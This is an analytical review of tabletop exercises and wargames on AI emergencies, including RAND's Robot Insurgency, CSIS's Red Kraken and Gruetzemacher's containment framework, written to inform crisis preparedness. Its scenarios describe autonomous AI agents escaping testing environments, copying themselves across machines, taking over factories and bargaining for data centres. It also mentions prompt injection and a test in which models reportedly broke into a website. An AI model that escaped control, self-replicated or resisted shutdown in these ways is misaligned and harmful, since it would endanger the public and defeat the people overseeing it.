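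One of the threats was a flood of false alarms. The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) reproduces part of an article about the exercise from Firehouse, a trade magazine. In the article's example, a fire department has received nine fake reports of a burning building and must decide how to respond to a tenth. If it sends fewer crews and the fire is real, people might die and the department might be liable.

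The department can't simply answer every call, because enough fake ones would use up its engines. If a county has 12 fire engines and each call occupies one for 40 minutes, the engines can attend 18 calls an hour. Two real calls an hour would normally use about a ninth of that capacity. But if someone uses AI voices to add nine fake calls for every real one, the county gets 20 calls an hour, more than its engines can attend. The attacker hasn't broken into any computer, so a cybersecurity team has nothing to repair.

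This exercise had the right players, since some of them represented the people who would have to deal with the false calls. It's harder to know what they concluded. The Center's announcement doesn't say how many people took part or list any gaps in preparedness. It quotes the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, who called the discussions a "wake-up call for government officials" and said that the threat was outpacing preparedness. He may well be right, but his organisation existed to campaign on the dangers of AI, and the players had seen presentations forecasting improvements in AI before they discussed the scenarios.

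The 6 to 12 months have now passed. Asking the same officials whether the false calls arrived would take little effort and would show whether the organisers had chosen the right threats.

### Congress and the Army face AI-backed cyberattacks

On 21 July 2026, members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China played the US government in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. A custom AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that organised the exercise, had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's own account, *Red Kraken*.

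The scenario began in summer 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. The players didn't know whether China was applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade. They then learned that Chinese hackers seemed to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private operators and whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse. The players included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández.

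Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute over ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five involved AI or the information it relies on, including the software that plans logistics, the sensors that feed it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a move on any target where it had three more tokens than its opponent.

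- In the first move, the lawmakers spread their tokens over old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
- In the second, they protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken returned to the ports and also attacked logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military.
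- In the third, the lawmakers again defended broadly, and Red Kraken went after undefended AI software that forecasts demand and routes cargo. Its aim had changed from stopping shipments to corrupting the information that planners use.

The rules made it very likely that the attacker would get through. CSIS doesn't give the number of tokens, but suppose each side has 30. If Washington spreads its tokens evenly across the ten targets, each gets three, and Beijing can win any one target with six tokens, or five targets with all 30. To be certain of losing nothing to an opponent who could put all 30 on one target, Washington would need 28 on every target, or 280 altogether. A real defender has a similar problem, so the rule is reasonable, but it makes the breaches weak evidence about American defences. The lawmakers' choices about what to leave undefended are more interesting. They repeatedly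 left out commercial logistics software, though this was only one run.

CSIS concluded from the wargame that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, and it recommended that Congress fund more games with such agents. The first claim needs a comparison that CSIS doesn't report, for example with the moves of human China specialists given the same tokens. CSIS also builds these games, so it has an interest in the recommendation. Its other advice depends less on the agent. It wants the government to find out which commercial software and AI systems military transport relies on, and to require contractors to have manual procedures and a tested way to return to an earlier version of a model. It also wants Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act long-term. The law protects companies that share information about threats, so CISA's voluntary playbook becomes less useful each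 time the law comes close to lapsing.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) reprints remarks to reporters by McCaul, who led the members' participation. He wasn't sure that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents to predict an opponent's responses. He wanted to explore including cyber weapons in military sales to other countries, and he said that Taiwan was badly prepared both militarily and in cyberspace. He probably didn't base this last conclusion on the game, which concerned American ports and software.

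Outsiders can't check much of this. According to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), CSIS planned to webcast only the opening statements. Reporters had to leave before play began so that the members could speak candidly, which is reasonable but leaves the organisers' short article as the main public record of what the members did. Members of Congress also wouldn't run the response to a real attack. They would decide, probably long beforehand, what powers and money the agencies had, so an exercise is useful to them mostly for the laws it makes them want to pass.

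The Army has held a similar exercise with technology executives. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, a story from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes a half-day event called AI TTX 2.0. Senior executives from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several security companies joined Army leaders to discuss a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adaptive cyberattacks. Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, said the event would help deliver the best capabilities to soldiers faster by improving how the Army works with industry. The companies would have to help in such a crisis, but they also sell to the Army, so the exercise was probably partly a conversation about procurement.

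Human attackers cause the emergencies in the Army and CSIS exercises, and apparently in CISA's first one, with AI as either their weapon or their target. CSIS begins its account by reporting that, during a test, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But the opponent in the CSIS game was a foreign state that used AI deliberately. RAND's Robot Insurgency covers an emergency in which nobody controls the AI, but a foreign state was again the opponent in the seven games on unrest over AI that Smith and colleagues ran between June 2025 and April 2026.

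### Britain and other governments

Britain is at an earlier stage and doesn't seem to have rehearsed an incident involving AI agents or scheduled a rehearsal. On 12 October 2026, the government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, were working on how to respond to one. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this is because such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the ones governments have prepared for. CISA held its first exercise before its playbook existed, so Britain needn't wait for a finished plan.

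The government is also considering how to identify and report near misses, in which an AI system almost causes serious harm. Records of real cases would help exercise designers by showing which safeguards failed first and how long staff took to notice. The government hasn't decided who would have to report and wants to work out the details with members of parliament, technical experts and the operators concerned.

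*UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the UK's Government Office for Science has also published five plausible AI futures to help officials make more robust policy. An official might check whether a plan for retraining workers would still make sense in each of them. This is useful, but it isn't practice for an emergency because the officials have no assigned roles, injects or time pressure.

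The Canadian exercise with CIGI and the sessions for senior German, Dutch and French officials were all national. The EU's own large exercise, Cyber Europe, simulates cyberattacks, and there seems to be no public account of EU institutions practising their response to a crisis caused by AI.

There also seems to be no public account of an AI emergency exercise by the governments of China, Singapore, Australia or Japan, though they may have held some privately, since governments often don't publicize their exercises. The absence is most noticeable in China, which has already included AI security in its national emergency plan. Listing a hazard in such a plan normally leads to drills eventually, but foreign governments that might have to coordinate with Beijing can't currently tell whether it has held any.

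### What the companies practise

A company that develops frontier AI needs to rehearse both containment and public affairs. Containment means finding out where a model is running, cutting off its access, saving the logs and warning the people it has harmed. Public affairs covers what the company tells the press, its customers and the politicians who want to know why the emergency happened. A company could handle public affairs very well even if it is very bad at containment.

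Most of what is publicly known about AI companies' preparations concerns public affairs. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the revolt that might follow a catastrophe (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that shuts down banking, internet access, power or water. They consider two possible causes, a swarm of rogue agents that escapes from a company's testing environment and a criminal who finds an unexpected use for a public model. But their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because they expect no regulation to pass now and want to influence what passes after a catastrophe.

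They assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to restrict AI. They also expect restrictions to be difficult. People can already download many capable models and run them without the developer, and building AI data centres has become so important to the economy that stopping might damage it. A proposal for a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI has support in both parties, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

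Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes the aim of this preparation as briefing Congress before anger shapes the legislation. There is a decent argument for doing so, because a frightened Congress might write a bad law in a week and the companies know things about their models that legislators don't. But one of the companies may have caused the disaster, and they would be using arguments they had prepared before they knew the facts. The companies might do better to rehearse with the government how they would establish the facts together.

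OpenAI is the only company that confirmed holding exercises. A spokesperson told Axios that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. These sound like tabletop exercises, but the statement doesn't specify which teams take part, how often they meet, or whether anyone practises shutting a model down. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the planning to the business continuity exercises that many large companies hold. The comparison is fair, although few of those companies expect to cause the disaster they are planning for. Many insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months.

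The companies have made some promises about containment. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its 2023 plan for managing catastrophic risks, recommended safety drills at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a severe failure of its safeguards. Both companies have since rewritten these documents, and the old versions do not show that anyone held the drills. Each company could settle the question by including in its regular safety reports the date of its last drill and the number of minutes it took to cut off the model. This would not reveal anything useful to an attacker.

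The difference between a person misusing AI and an AI system acting on its own matters for any drill, but news reports can blur it. Axios described a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which one hacker allegedly used several AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Digital Trends described the same campaign as rogue AI agents attacking two banks. Investigators would look for a person in the first case and a runaway system in the second, so a company that had rehearsed only one might spend its first hours on the wrong search.

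The table lists the exercises that involved officials, legislators or companies likely to take part in a real response. It leaves out RAND's American games.

| Exercise | Who took part | Emergency | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 people from US agencies and technology companies | Attack on an AI system | The scenario |
| CISA, later in 2024 | Roughly 100 people from AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments | AI security incident | The scenario, and the playbook that the players had tested in draft |
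| Center for AI Policy, January 2025 | Public safety officials, federal agencies, AI experts | AI-driven disruption of emergency services | A press release and part of a magazine article |
| CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, spring 2025 | Participants in a full-day session with the Canadian government | AI threats to national security | A report with preliminary findings |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 15 to 20 senior officials per session | Criminals exploiting a state-backed model | A report |
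| US Army, AI TTX 2.0 | Army leaders and technology executives | Adaptive AI cyberattacks in an Indo-Pacific crisis | A news story |
| CSIS, July 2026 | House members and staff | AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis | A short article on the three moves |
| OpenAI, dates unknown | OpenAI's own teams | A range of undisclosed scenarios | A spokesperson's statement |

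## What did players do when an AI system had escaped control?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gives the fullest public record of players facing an AI that nobody controls. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials, so the other three mostly show what analysts would advise. Smith and colleagues invited serving officials from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations.

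### An attack with no known author

The players first meet after attacks on vehicles, robots and utilities have killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the players have to advise the President without knowing who is responsible.

All four groups argued about who or what was responsible, and their advice on whether to confront China or work with it depended on the answer. If it was China, players said the attack was an act of war and the United States should respond assertively enough to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread.

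Multiple players in every group wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. How sure they would need to be before confronting China depends on how bad they think each mistake would be. If p is the probability that China is guilty, and confronting an innocent China would be three times as bad as cooperating with a guilty one, then confrontation has an expected harm of 3(1 − p) and cooperation has an expected harm of p. Confrontation is therefore better only if p exceeds 75%. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, the threshold is about 91%. Two players could therefore agree about the evidence and still give opposite advice. Smith and colleagues don't report probabilities, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement was about who did it and how much was about how bad each mistake would be.

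The players chose to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They considered these no-regret actions, though a hospital could have good reason to regret being cut off from its records if the isolated data centre turned out to be clean. But all of the actions would limit the damage under any of the explanations, and none commits the country to a conflict with China. At the end of the session the facilitator asks players to judge their earlier advice with hindsight, but Smith and colleagues don't separately report what the players said about these actions.

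Every group worried about further attacks, and this uncertainty made players favour more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. That is understandable but dangerous, because they couldn't safely choose a forceful action without knowing whom they were fighting.

All four groups wanted to shut down the systems that the attackers might use or damage, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use, reach the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad, and have manual backups. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines in case the attackers had already compromised the software. In two sessions, players also discussed what the government should have done beforehand, including how such switches would affect security and civil rights. The security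 worry seems serious because a remote switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would be an attractive target for attackers.

The players wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure so that they could unplug it before the attackers reached it. Instead, they used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which are broad categories such as energy and health care. But Smith and colleagues don't list Homeland Security among the departments that serving officials came from. Someone from the department might have known of a better list, or confirmed that there isn't one. The exercise shows that these players didn't know what to unplug, but it is weaker evidence about what the government knows.

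### The cause turns out to be AI

A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and have begun to take over factories.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were uncertain how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Players also wanted to capture and study copies of the agents to find out who had made them and whether the attack was an accident. Some suggested that the government build this capability itself, while others preferred a rapid partnership with AI laboratories.

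In every group, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during the attack. This is risky because, if the agents have entered the data centres, they might tamper with any model that a company trains there.

Destroying only some of the agents might gain very little time. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day and nothing else limits it. If the United States destroyed 99% of all copies, the number would recover in log₂(100) days, or about 6.6. If half of the copies ran on American machines and the government destroyed all of those, the number would recover in one day. Nobody can know a fictional opponent's doubling time, but whatever it is, a country that clears only its own machines gains a few doublings at most unless it hosts nearly all the copies.

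All four groups of players thought that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI set up before a crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the United States while it dealt with the attack. Both requests are reasonable, but they could interfere with each other. If the United States sent ships towards Taiwan as a deterrent, China might think the United States was preparing for the confrontation that players had discussed a week earlier. Explaining such a move would be one of the best uses of the back channel.

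One group noticed that agents that had spread this far would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks, so the government might have no reliable way to contact companies, allies or the public. This problem affects nearly all of the advice, because every group's recommended response required large-scale coordination with all three.

Two groups discussed what to ask of civilians. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second, some players argued that the threat was large enough to call for something like civil defence, in which people might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck the systems needed to end the crisis, and neither group reached a consensus. One compromise would be to ask people to switch off and unplug their own devices, which they could reverse if the government turned out to be wrong. Smith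 and colleagues don't mention whether anyone proposed this.

| What players did or wanted | Runs |
|---|---|
| Debated who was responsible and wanted faster attribution | All four |
| Feared further attacks | All four |
| Wanted to shut down threatened systems but doubted that the government could | All four |
| Wanted to attack the agents but were uncertain how | All four |
| Wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care | All four |
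| Thought cooperation with China was vital | All four |
| Discussed the public's reaction | Two |
| Discussed the effect of off switches on security and civil rights | Two |
| Warned that the agents might have compromised telecommunications | One |

Smith and colleagues don't say how many runs produced some of the other requests, including rules of engagement for fighting an AI and deterrents against other states. The counts they do give are a poor guide to importance. The warning about telecommunications came up only once, but it is arguably the most useful remark in the report. The report's opening summary attributes the need for secure communications to "many participants", so someone who reads only the summary would miss that three of the four groups apparently overlooked it.

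### How much did the scenario decide?

All four groups worked from nearly the same script, so a finding shared by all four may come from the script. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems "to contain AI agents", and the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, so it's unsurprising that every group discussed a shutdown. Their doubts about whether a shutdown was possible are more informative, because the synopsis doesn't state that it would fail.

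The agents' silence also shaped the findings. Players said that they needed to understand a rogue AI's motivations and psychology in order to communicate with it. But the designers had given the agents no known motives and never let them communicate, so players were almost bound to reach that conclusion. An AI that sent messages would have raised different problems. For example, it might have offered to restore the water supply in return for control of a data centre, and the players would have had to decide whether to believe it and whether to bargain.

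The spread of the agents probably mattered most. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible and concluded that the country must prepare beforehand. The designers had built this difficulty into the scenario by letting the agents spread worldwide during a week in which the players could do nothing. In the first turn, the players had advised isolating suspect data centres, which might have slowed the spread. But the script was fixed, so the exercise can't show whether the no-regret actions would have worked.

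In the second turn, investigators also confirmed that the agents were autonomous, a certainty players might never have in a real crisis. Intelligence agencies might disagree for weeks. The agents might also have escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which would make China both partly to blame and essential to the response. The players treated confrontation and cooperation as alternatives, and a mixed case like this would have tested how far they could combine them.

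Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, arguing that its potential scale justifies the attention even though nobody knows what form it would take. Girven describes the games as a source of "structured feedback" for a policy area that is still largely speculative. A grim script suits that purpose because a mild one would give the players little to plan for. But the exercise is not evidence that a rogue AI would be nearly unstoppable, because the designers wrote that into the script in advance.

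### A suspected escape from one laboratory

In its Washington simulation on 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology rehearsed an earlier stage of the same kind of emergency, when an escape was only suspected. The session ran alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. Teams played American bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's, whereas the players in Robot Insurgency could only guess how Beijing would react.

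The teams debated how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system, and where the legal and ethical limits lay. The Institute's account omits their decisions and the number of players, so it is better evidence of which questions arise than of how officials would answer them. The players had just heard about the Institute's research on AI risks, including malicious use and system failures, which probably influenced the questions they raised.

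One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and he thought it impossible to write one that covered every possible threat. He is probably right about a complete manual, but the RAND players' no-regret actions suggest that part of the response is the same whatever the cause. A government could write down who may order a data centre to disconnect, and whom they must call, without predicting which emergency will come.

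The Institute concluded that current crisis response models might not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. The organisers had made the scenario fast and ambiguous, so the exercise is only weak evidence for this. They might have learned more by timing how long each team took to agree that an escape had happened and recording what convinced them.

The Institute planned to use the workshop in its next phase of research on loss of control. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-hosted the simulation, has since worked on recognising an escape early. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the intelligence practice of "indications and warning", which means watching for agreed signs that a threat is developing. Its framework has five severity levels, which Verma says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* should help policymakers identify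 when to pause, take stock and intervene before the risk grows. A good test would be to give several groups the ambiguous intelligence from the 2025 simulation and see whether they chose the same level. If their choices differed widely, a policymaker couldn't rely on the scale to decide when to act.

### RAND's later games

RAND has since combined observations from 26 games that it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, one in Europe and one in Korea, and the other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Robot Insurgency was not among them. The aim was to identify the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought necessary for a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse", so loss of control was only part of the subject.

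Combining results from different scenarios helps separate the players' views from the details of any one script. If players in a European energy crisis and players in a cyberattack both ask for a way to shut machines down selectively, neither scenario alone can explain the request. But all 26 games are set in a future where AGI has advanced faster than governance, so the players could hardly conclude that existing institutions would cope. Each scenario was also played only about five times on average, and RAND wrote all the scripts.

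A separate RAND report on the economic and social effects of AGI also draws on 26 games, run between April 2025 and May 2026 using the Business and Civil Society scenario and one called Economic Crisis. The two reports share a scenario and most of their dates, so they may share some games, and adding their totals to get 52 could count those games twice.

Some requests recur in very different crises. The economic report recommends that the government learn to evaluate frontier AI itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on what the laboratories report, and that it write playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, up to emergency intervention. Robot Insurgency's players, who were dealing with rogue agents rather than unemployment, had asked for rapid analysis of AI models and a way to coordinate shutdowns with companies. The script is a less likely explanation for this agreement than for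 the agreement among the four Robot Insurgency groups, though the two exercises shared a facilitation method and some assumptions.

### Extremely costly or impossible?

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions of "loss of control" include failures that already happen in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo therefore grade incidents by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The death toll in Robot Insurgency is 26, lower than in many ordinary disasters, but the harm is harder to interrupt because the AI can copy itself onto new machines while the government is meeting.

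Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concentrates on catastrophic cases. He uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He treats these two possibilities as separate planning problems. The government needs a response plan for the first, but no response will help in the second, so the only useful work is done beforehand.

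He calls advance preparation resilience. Robots could have hardware that rejects commands without cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Such measures rely on limits that even a very intelligent system can't get around, and he argues that they could turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one. Stocks of food and medicine also add to resilience, because leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the population can survive it.

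For the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher proposes containment, which means cutting off what the AI needs in order to operate. He sorts the measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** measures affect no more than about one data centre.
- **Class 1** measures disrupt infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down cloud regions, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. He expects that this would affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

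Most of the measures the Robot Insurgency players wanted fall into the first two classes. The electromagnetic pulse belongs in the third, and some of their plans to unplug critical infrastructure might too, depending on how much they unplugged. The players asked for estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency measures, which they would need in order to choose between the classes.

After containing an AI, the government would still have to remove it before restoring power and networks, or the AI could start again from the remaining copies. An adversarial AI might have hidden dormant copies on ordinary devices. In RAND's exercise, the players discussed how to attack the agents and how to restore infrastructure from backups, but Smith and colleagues don't report anyone asking how the government would know it was safe to switch everything back on. A third turn could start with hospitals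 demanding power and an intelligence chief who is only 80% sure that the agents are gone.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes an AI that deliberately undermines human control from an accident, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly, because officials can reset them soon afterwards. Against a deliberate threat, he wants leaders to escalate in steps and keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is over. A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if someone tampers with it. That is sensible for a delivery robot, but disconnecting a water plant also stops the water supply, so the plant would need the manual backups that the RAND players requested.

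The players wanted to know whether the attack was accidental or intentional, which is information this scheme requires. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that the response should still work even if these are done badly. But the RAND players couldn't agree on a response until they knew the cause, which suggests otherwise. The no-regret actions partly resolve this conflict, because a government can isolate a suspect data centre before it knows whose agents are inside. This doesn't apply to the most drastic measures, though. Gruetzemacher says a class 2 shutdown requires extremely high confidence, which he concedes officials may not get quickly.

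He suggests that protocols may be needed to make shutdown the default when nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. The group that worried about telecommunications would have faced this situation. Such a protocol would let a government respond even after it lost communications, but a power-station operator who has lost contact with the capital can't easily tell a rogue AI from an ordinary network failure, and a mistaken shutdown would itself be a catastrophe.

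People in the middle of a crisis may not know whether regaining control is impossible or possible but damaging. If leaders wrongly decide that it is impossible, they may give up while containment could still work. If they wrongly decide that it is possible, they may cut off power to millions of people and still not regain control. Robot Insurgency placed its players close to the boundary between the two, so their pessimism about the response doesn't reveal much about cases where the agents have spread less.

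An exercise about response would be more informative if it began in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable AI has become independent and before it has made backup copies elsewhere. The Institute's simulation may have started near this point, but it soon added a foreign power and a Chinese breakthrough. Smith and colleagues have proposed another version of Robot Insurgency in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Running this version and the original with similar groups would show whether players with better defences contain the agents earlier, and whether they still want to use an electromagnetic pulse.

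## What did players do when people or rival states were using AI against them?

Players in Robot Insurgency had nobody to threaten or bargain with. In most other published games, people or states are behind the danger, which gives players more options and more to disagree about.

### Viral Uplift

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several governments and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists, have to deal with the outbreak and try to prevent another.

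Players mainly disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Shenk and colleagues report that players also disagreed about whether AI was a force multiplier for biological threats, which would make existing weapons programmes more effective, or a game changer, which might let people succeed who could never have run a programme.

The answer to the second disagreement largely determines the answer to the first, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 groups are trying to make a weapon, and AI gives each a 2% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 33%, but it drops to 4% if intelligence agencies stop 18 of the groups. Now suppose AI is a game changer, and 2,000 groups and individuals each have a 1% chance. Stopping 90% of them still leaves a chance of about 87% that at least one succeeds. Restricting the models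 so that each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed leaves almost the same chance. Doing both reduces it to about 18%, which is still alarming.

The players apparently came to a similar view. According to the website ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues, they saw a need for both approaches but thought containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. They prioritized resilience, including more medical countermeasures and better detection of threats.

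The players wanted better biological surveillance and early warning more than any other capability. Those on either side of the dispute could support it, and it would also help against a natural epidemic. But a scenario that includes a pandemic is bound to make early detection look valuable. If spies had learned of a plot a month before the release, the players might have put intelligence work first.

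Players also debated when the United States should escalate and what might deter an attacker. The accident makes deterrence harder because a threat that could discourage a government from using a virus can't prevent a laboratory leak. At best, the laboratory's owner might take more care if it expected other countries to hold it responsible.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that also works on biological risks, held a tabletop exercise on the misuse of AI in biology at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, with senior players from government, industry, universities and think tanks in several countries. NTI (2025) concluded that there were "pragmatic solutions" and criticised both AI evangelists and pessimists. It also expects the barriers facing malicious actors to fall as AI tools for designing biological systems improve and spread. RAND's players were still arguing about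 how much difference AI would make, and NTI's exercise can't settle that argument because its scenario assumes devastating misuse.

### Societal Warfare and Cyber Surprise

In the Societal Warfare scenario, China uses Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI to stir up unrest, and the campaign later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players of the seven games included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

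The players' main difficulty was deciding who was responsible in time to respond. For example, a crowd outside a data centre might include people who have lost their jobs, people whom Chinese accounts encouraged to come, and a saboteur using both as cover. Players worried that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be too weak or too slow against such a mixture. RAND recommends developing asymmetric responses, meaning responses in a different area from the attack, and agreeing with allies on how to attribute such campaigns and respond to them together.

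This was more a shared frustration than a dispute between two camps. Players also thought the propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. That is plausible, but the finding is best read as the players' opinion about American society, because nobody in the game played the public and RAND's designers decided that the campaign would lead to violence.

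RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, through worker retraining, education about AI and credible safety commitments from AI companies. These measures would be worthwhile even if China did nothing. But if officials see trust as a security matter and believe a foreign power is using a protest, they may investigate protesters who might have a legitimate complaint about their jobs.

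Less is known about what players did in Cyber Surprise. In October 2025 Girven listed it among the scenarios that would get their own reports, but RAND later pooled it with four other scenarios in its synthesis of 26 games, so it is hard to tell which requests came from players facing a cyberattack. Clearer evidence about AI-enabled hacking comes from the European sessions that Shamir and colleagues ran, in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, and from the CSIS game with members of Congress.

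### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots involves no attacks. American intelligence reports that China's moonshot aims to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company that claims to have already reached AGI then asks for direct government support.

Predd and colleagues report that players' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente with China.

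Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. An American company's six-month lead over China, for example, could be decisive if AGI let the United States stop China from catching up. Otherwise, the United States might provoke a crisis with China to protect a lead that would last only half a year. Players who believed the advantage would last wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

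All of this depends on whether the company is telling the truth, and a company asking for government support has reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to assess technical claims for itself, at home and abroad. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. The government should probably check the company's claim before sharing classified data, because it can stop paying a subsidy but can't remove what a company's model has learned from the data.

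The players also wanted a framework for the government to collaborate with the companies as the technology becomes more powerful. That is far short of nationalisation. An entente with China was harder to explore because every player was on the American side, so nobody was there to reject an offer, or to accept it and then cheat.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, two teams play rival governments, such as the United States and China, and two play rival technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among possible projects. All the teams commit to their choices before the facilitator announces any results, and they can keep some choices secret. The game also tracks each team's budget and its soft, military and cyber power.

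The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. None of the four teams plays the AI. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Often more than one team builds it on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three.

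Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that three facilitators, over the 43 games, noticed teams usually splitting into national blocs. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with the US government, but they deceived it more often and frequently wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation.

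Players spied on each other from early on, and most teams used underhanded tactics in private while condemning them in public. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. As they approached the most advanced AI, they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader, for example with a cyber operation to halt its research. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, and military conflict never improved the ending. The facilitators thought building up armies was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because other teams could see the armies.

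States mostly competed through companies, by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. Direct competition between states occurred in a large minority of games and often required nationalisation. The Chinese government took companies over more readily than the American one, which usually tried only late in the game. Part of this difference comes from the rules. American teams must pass extra checks to nationalise a company, representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, which helps explain why fewer of them succeeded.

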